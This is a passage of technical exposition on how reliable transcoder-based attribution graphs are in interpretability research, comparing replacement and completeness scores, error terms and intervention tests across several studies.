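Shorter paths explain most of the advantage of cross-layer transcoders in one of Ameisen and colleagues' comparisons. For a sentence ending in "telephone", cross-layer and ordinary per-layer transcoders have almost equal completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, but their replacement scores are 0.61 and 0.37, which means that errors supply 39 and 63 percent of the influence. On another prompt, the average path lengths were 2.3 steps for cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 for per-layer ones. Raising 0.80 to the power 2.3 gives 0.60, and raising 0.78 to the power 3.7 gives 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores.

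Later work reports somewhat higher scores on smaller models. *CLT-Forge*, a library for training cross-layer transcoders, gives figures for two of these models, and a 2025 review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues gives one for GPT-2. The GPT-2 figure is for per-layer transcoders with a "skip connection", an added linear map from the MLP's input to its output.

| Source | Model | Transcoders | Replacement | Completeness |
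|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model | Per-layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model | Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Lindsey and colleagues | GPT-2 | Per-layer, with skip | 0.72 | not given |
| *CLT-Forge* (2026) | GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B | Cross-layer | about 0.8 | 0.95 |

The prompts, dictionary sizes and numbers of active latents differ, so the table does not show that the method itself has improved. Activations in larger models are still hard to reconstruct. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained cross-layer transcoders for the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base. With 10 active latents per token in every layer, average FVU was 27.6 percent, and it exceeded 40 percent in layers 15 to 19. Letting the layers share the same total of 360 active latents lowered the average to 27.1 percent and improved both graph scores. Reconstruction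 became slightly worse in the last nine layers and better in the other 27.

The graphs that people read are less complete than the full ones because researchers remove weak parts and count them as errors. For an acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues obtained a completeness score of 0.87 with 236 parts and 0.70 with the 55 parts that their default setting keeps. Some tools also use the same names for stricter scores. Those in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) count only latents in a labelled group.

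Because the scores use absolute values, an error with a small share of the influence can still determine whether a latent is active. If a latent receives +5 and −4 from other latents and +1 from an error, the error supplies 10 percent of the influence but half of the net input of 2. If the latent needs an input of 1.5 to become active, it would be inactive without the error. We can find such cases by applying the margin test to each important latent, using its encoder weights as the readout and its activation threshold as the cutoff.

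The graph scores also do not always improve when other measures of accuracy do. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-2 transcoders so that the model with all of them spliced in would match the original's predictions. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but average FVU rose slightly, from 0.226 to 0.23, and the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. Skip connections lowered reconstruction error but generally did not improve the replacement score in GPT-2. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the added linear map passes on errors from earlier layers.

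Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons of each MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear correction to the output. This gave a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a much higher FVU. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour. A claim about behaviour may therefore not need a low FVU, but even a moderate FVU may be too high if the error lies in directions that affect behaviour.

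### Checking a graph against the model

The local replacement model matches the original model's values exactly on the input it was built for, but it may not correctly predict the effect of a change. Suppose an MLP multiplies its input by 2 and a transcoder multiplies it by 1.5. For an input of 2, the true output is 4 and the transcoder gives 3, so an error term of 1 makes up the difference. If the input rises to 4 and the error term stays fixed, the replacement model gives 7, but the true output is 8. The graph therefore predicts a rise of 3, when the true rise is 4.

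Ameisen and colleagues therefore test their graphs by changing latents in the original model. For 20 prompts, they ablated each latent in the graph and compared the effects on later latents with the influence the graph assigned to each pair. The rank correlation was 0.72. As they point out, direct edges are almost certain to pass such a test, because the experiment also holds the attention weights fixed and the edges then follow from the model's parameters. The test is informative because it also checks whether the indirect effects appear.

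In a broader test, they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared difference of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries did not help and seemed to do slightly worse. The direction of the effects became less accurate gradually, but their size could be badly wrong, perhaps because the local model's frozen normalization does not adjust when the norm of the residual stream increases.

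A graph's predictions are reasonably good for effects a few layers away and much less reliable over many layers. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues mostly changed groups of latents and checked whether the effects went in the expected direction, which is an easier test. They often had to set latents to negative multiples of their original activations, because setting them to zero did not change the output enough. They suspect that the latents capture only part of each mechanism and that the rest keeps working when the latents are off.

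### What a large error term leaves unexplained

Adding an error term makes a sum exact even for a dictionary of random directions, so exactness alone is not evidence of understanding. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) draws this conclusion from the experiment by Marks and colleagues, writing that "the interpretable part of the circuit depends on an uninterpreted remainder". Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its influence comes from errors. According to Lindsey and colleagues, error terms are in many cases "simply too prevalent" for researchers to trace the important circuits.

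Marks and colleagues defend the error term as a principled way to separate what the latents explain from what the SAEs have not yet captured. They expected better SAEs to shrink it, and noticed that circuits found with better SAEs did assign less of the total effect to errors. Leaving the error out would change the model under study and hide how much the explanation was missing. Ameisen and colleagues reply that they found interesting mechanisms despite the errors, that their circuits are only partial descriptions, and that a graph provides hypotheses to test with experiments.

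Interventions on the original model give good evidence that a mechanism exists. If removing a latent changes the answer as predicted, the latent matters, even if half the influence in the graph comes from errors. Such interventions do not show that the circuit is complete or that the model uses no other mechanism, because another mechanism could be in the error. Eliminating the error is not enough to make a graph useful either. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that a graph built from all the MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1.0, but such a graph has far too many parts to read.

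In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a user disguises a request for malware with irregular capital letters and the model refuses. The graph is almost entirely error at the disguised words. Researchers can still test whether the refusal latents active at the end of the prompt cause the refusal, but they cannot use the graph to find which part of the request activated those latents.
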